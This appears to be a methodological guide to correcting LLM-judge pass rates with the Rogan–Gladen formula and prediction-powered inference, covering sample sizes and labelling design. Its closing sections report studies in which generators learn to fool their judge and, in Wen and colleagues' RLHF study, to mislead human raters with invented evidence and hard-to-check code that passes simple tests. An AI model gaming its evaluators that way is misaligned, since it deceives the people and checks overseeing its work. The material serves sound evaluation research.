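Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulation of a judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the 95 per cent confidence intervals around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, while those around the raw pass rate almost never did.

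The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge does better than chance, and that its error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the outputs whose quality is being estimated. It allows the share of correct outputs to differ between the two sets. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that lets the error rates vary between groups of outputs, which helps if a judge is much worse on, say, long answers.

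Dividing by the judge's discrimination (TPR − FPR) magnifies every error in the inputs. If discrimination is 0.50, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a two-point error in the estimate, and at 0.05 it becomes a 20-point error. If discrimination is zero, the pass rate contains no information about how many outputs are right.

### Why old error rates mislead

A selection loop tends to break the assumption that error rates stay the same. In the mildest of Zhou's three self-play runs, the final pass rate was 0.918, but about 20 per cent of the answers were correct. The table shows that pass rate corrected with the judge's error rates from before and after training.

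| Error rates measured | FPR | TPR | Calculation | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 0.964 | (0.918 − 0.651) / 0.313 | 85% |
| After two rounds | 0.906 | 0.965 | (0.918 − 0.906) / 0.059 | 20% |

Zhou reports the error rates but not these corrections. The second row had to be correct because the pass rate of 0.918 follows from the final error rates and the final accuracy. The first row shows that a developer who carefully validated the judge before the run, then applied the textbook correction, would have overestimated accuracy by 65 points. The raw pass rate overestimates it by 72 points, so the correction would have removed little of the error while making the estimate look more trustworthy.

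The labels therefore have to come from the final round. Even then, with a judge this weak, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-positive rate. If the developer measured the final rate as 0.896 instead of 0.906, the estimate would rise from 20 to 32 per cent, and a measurement of 0.916 would lower it to 4 per cent.

Reusing a judge's error rates across different models causes the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with biology questions whose answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind (confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3 points behind). The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on Qwen's answers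 but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of rates could suit both. The generators at the start and end of a selection loop are also two different models, and selection gives reason to expect the judge's error rates to differ between them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by the judge's discrimination. It starts from the judge's average on a large set of outputs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small labelled set:

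estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs).

Suppose that the judge accepts 92 per cent of 10,000 final outputs. People label another 200, chosen at random, and accept 21 per cent of them, while the judge accepts 93 per cent of the same 200. PPI estimates that people would accept 92 + (21 − 93) = 20 per cent of the final outputs. The judge's acceptance rate is slightly higher on the labelled sample than on the 10,000, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good outputs. PPI therefore lowers the human acceptance rate from 21 to 20 per cent.

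If the judge's verdicts are mostly noise, this adjustment adds noise too. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For Zhou's final judge it is about 0.13, which would give 21 + 0.13 × (92 − 93), or 20.9 per cent. A bad judge therefore does little harm, because the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels.

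PPI also needs fresh labels. With labels from before training, ordinary PPI would adjust Zhou's final pass rate to 41 per cent, which is better than 85 per cent but still twice the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that PPI becomes biased if the share of correct outputs differs between the labelled set and the rest, even when the judge's error rates are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen formula handles that case, so it has some advantage for a developer who must reuse old labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates are stable. Developers running a selection loop rarely have good reason to think this.

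In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below the confidence interval (5.9 to 23.7). Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's discrimination for each model and weakening the claim when discrimination is low, instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

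### How many labels a judge can save

With plenty of unlabelled outputs, the benefit of PPI++ depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

effective labels = actual labels / (1 − *r*²).

The table applies this to a case where 20 per cent of outputs are correct and people label 200 chosen at random. These labels alone would give a margin of error of ±5.5 percentage points. The first judge is hypothetical, and the other two have the error rates from Zhou's run.

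| Judge | Discrimination | Margin, correction formula | Margin, PPI++ | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of right and 5% of wrong outputs | 0.90 | ±3.4 points | ±2.9 points | about 750 |
| Zhou's judge before training | 0.31 | ±19 points | ±5.3 points | 217 |
| Zhou's judge after training | 0.06 | ±64 points | ±5.5 points | 201 |

An excellent judge makes the human labels nearly four times as informative. The judge that a generator has learned to fool adds as much information as one extra label for every 200, and using its verdicts in the correction formula gives a far worse estimate than ignoring them.

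Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a condition under which the correction formula beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong outputs, it needs a discrimination of at least 0.71, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are correct. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot responses is better, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

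In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many labels a judge can save. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased method using the judge and a random sample of labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof assumes pass-or-fail labels and a judge that is right at least half the time. In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller. With pass-or-fail verdicts, savings exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

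The limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than solving, as with Countdown puzzles. It matters most when the loop succeeds, because the generator may then become more accurate than its judge.

More recent figures for human preferences also suggest that a judge only modestly reduces the number of human labels needed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices between chatbot responses 68.3 per cent of the time. At this rate of agreement, if each side won about half the comparisons, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 231 human labels alone. The paper proposes predicting where the judge and people are likely to agree, and using the judge's verdicts only there.

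*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends calculating the number of effective labels to decide whether a judge is worth including. It advises aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61 between the judge and people. In a loop, kappa also has to be measured on final-round outputs.

### Drawing the sample

A developer can collect the labels as follows:

1. Draw tasks at random and take one final-round output for each. Ten outputs for the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten outputs for different tasks. If users will see only the outputs that the judge accepts, sample from those.
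2. Have a second judge score the final outputs too, and label extra ones on which the two judges disagree. Record how many outputs of each kind there are, so that the extra labels don't distort the total.
3. Mix in outputs from the first round, in random order, and hide both the round and the judges' verdicts. Raters then apply the same standard to old and new outputs, and can't reward the new ones for being new.
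4. Have at least two people label each output independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Report how often the first two disagreed.

Suppose two judges agree on 9,000 of 10,000 final outputs and disagree on the other 1,000. People label 200 of the agreed outputs and accept 160, then label 100 of the disputed outputs and accept 30. Pooling the labels would give 190 of 300, or 63 per cent, which is too low because disputed outputs make up a third of the sample but a tenth of the total. Weighting each group by its share of the total gives 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 75 per cent, with a margin of error of 5.1 points. A simple random sample of 300 would have a margin of 4.9 points but include only about 30 disputed outputs, so the extra evidence on where the judges go wrong adds only 0.2 points to the margin. Labelling only the disputed outputs would miss the errors that both judges share.

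The number of labels needed for a simple random sample is

labels = 1.96² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / margin².

| Purpose | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Within 10 points, worst case (true rate of 50%) | 97 |
| Within 5 points, true rate of 20% or 80% | 246 |
| Within 5 points, worst case | 385 |
| Change between two rounds within 5 points, worst case | 769 per round |

The last row assumes separate tasks for each round. Using the same tasks in both rounds usually reduces the number of outputs needed, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. The table counts outputs, so having two people rate each one would double the labeling work.

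If people find no errors in *n* random checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so 100 checks without an error can't rule out an error rate of 3 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 checks would find no errors about 5 per cent of the time. Zhou's blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which gives an upper limit of 0.8 per cent under this rule. Zhou uses a slightly more cautious interval and reports 1.0 per cent.

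The theory in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) implies that people have to keep labelling for as long as a loop runs with an imperfect judge, although they can label less often if the judge is better.

### When people are misled too

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but a generator that has learned to convince a judge may also convince people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they trained against two reward models that imitated human judgements. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest unit tests, because human reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

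Thirty-five people then had three minutes to check each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

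Correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' own tests, and the reviewers made more mistakes even though they spent slightly longer reviewing it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer was true. The generator received a passage cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. With a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.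 They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but expected these to explain less of the effect there.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the missing passage as realistic because busy people can't check a long source either. The critique is still persuasive about ordinary training, where developers would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about. But the human error rates were measured, and a reward model that can't check the facts closely resembles a reference-free judge grading answers beyond its knowledge. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that selection for plausibility can mislead people, but weak evidence about how often training does so.

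Raters may judge more accurately than those in Wen and colleagues' study if they have more time, better tests or more expertise. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, so the questions were answerable with enough care. For programs, a thorough test suite would catch many errors that the reviewers' few simple tests missed. For medical or legal work, the raters should be specialists who can look things up. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' expertise, so their study can't show how much either would help.

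A developer can measure how often raters miss errors by adding to their queue about 100 outputs from the final round that a specialist has confirmed are wrong. If the raters accept 30 of them, their false-positive rate is about 30 per cent, and their labels need correcting just as the judge's do. In that case, 100 slow expert checks may be more useful than 400 quick ones, although the margin of error is twice as wide.
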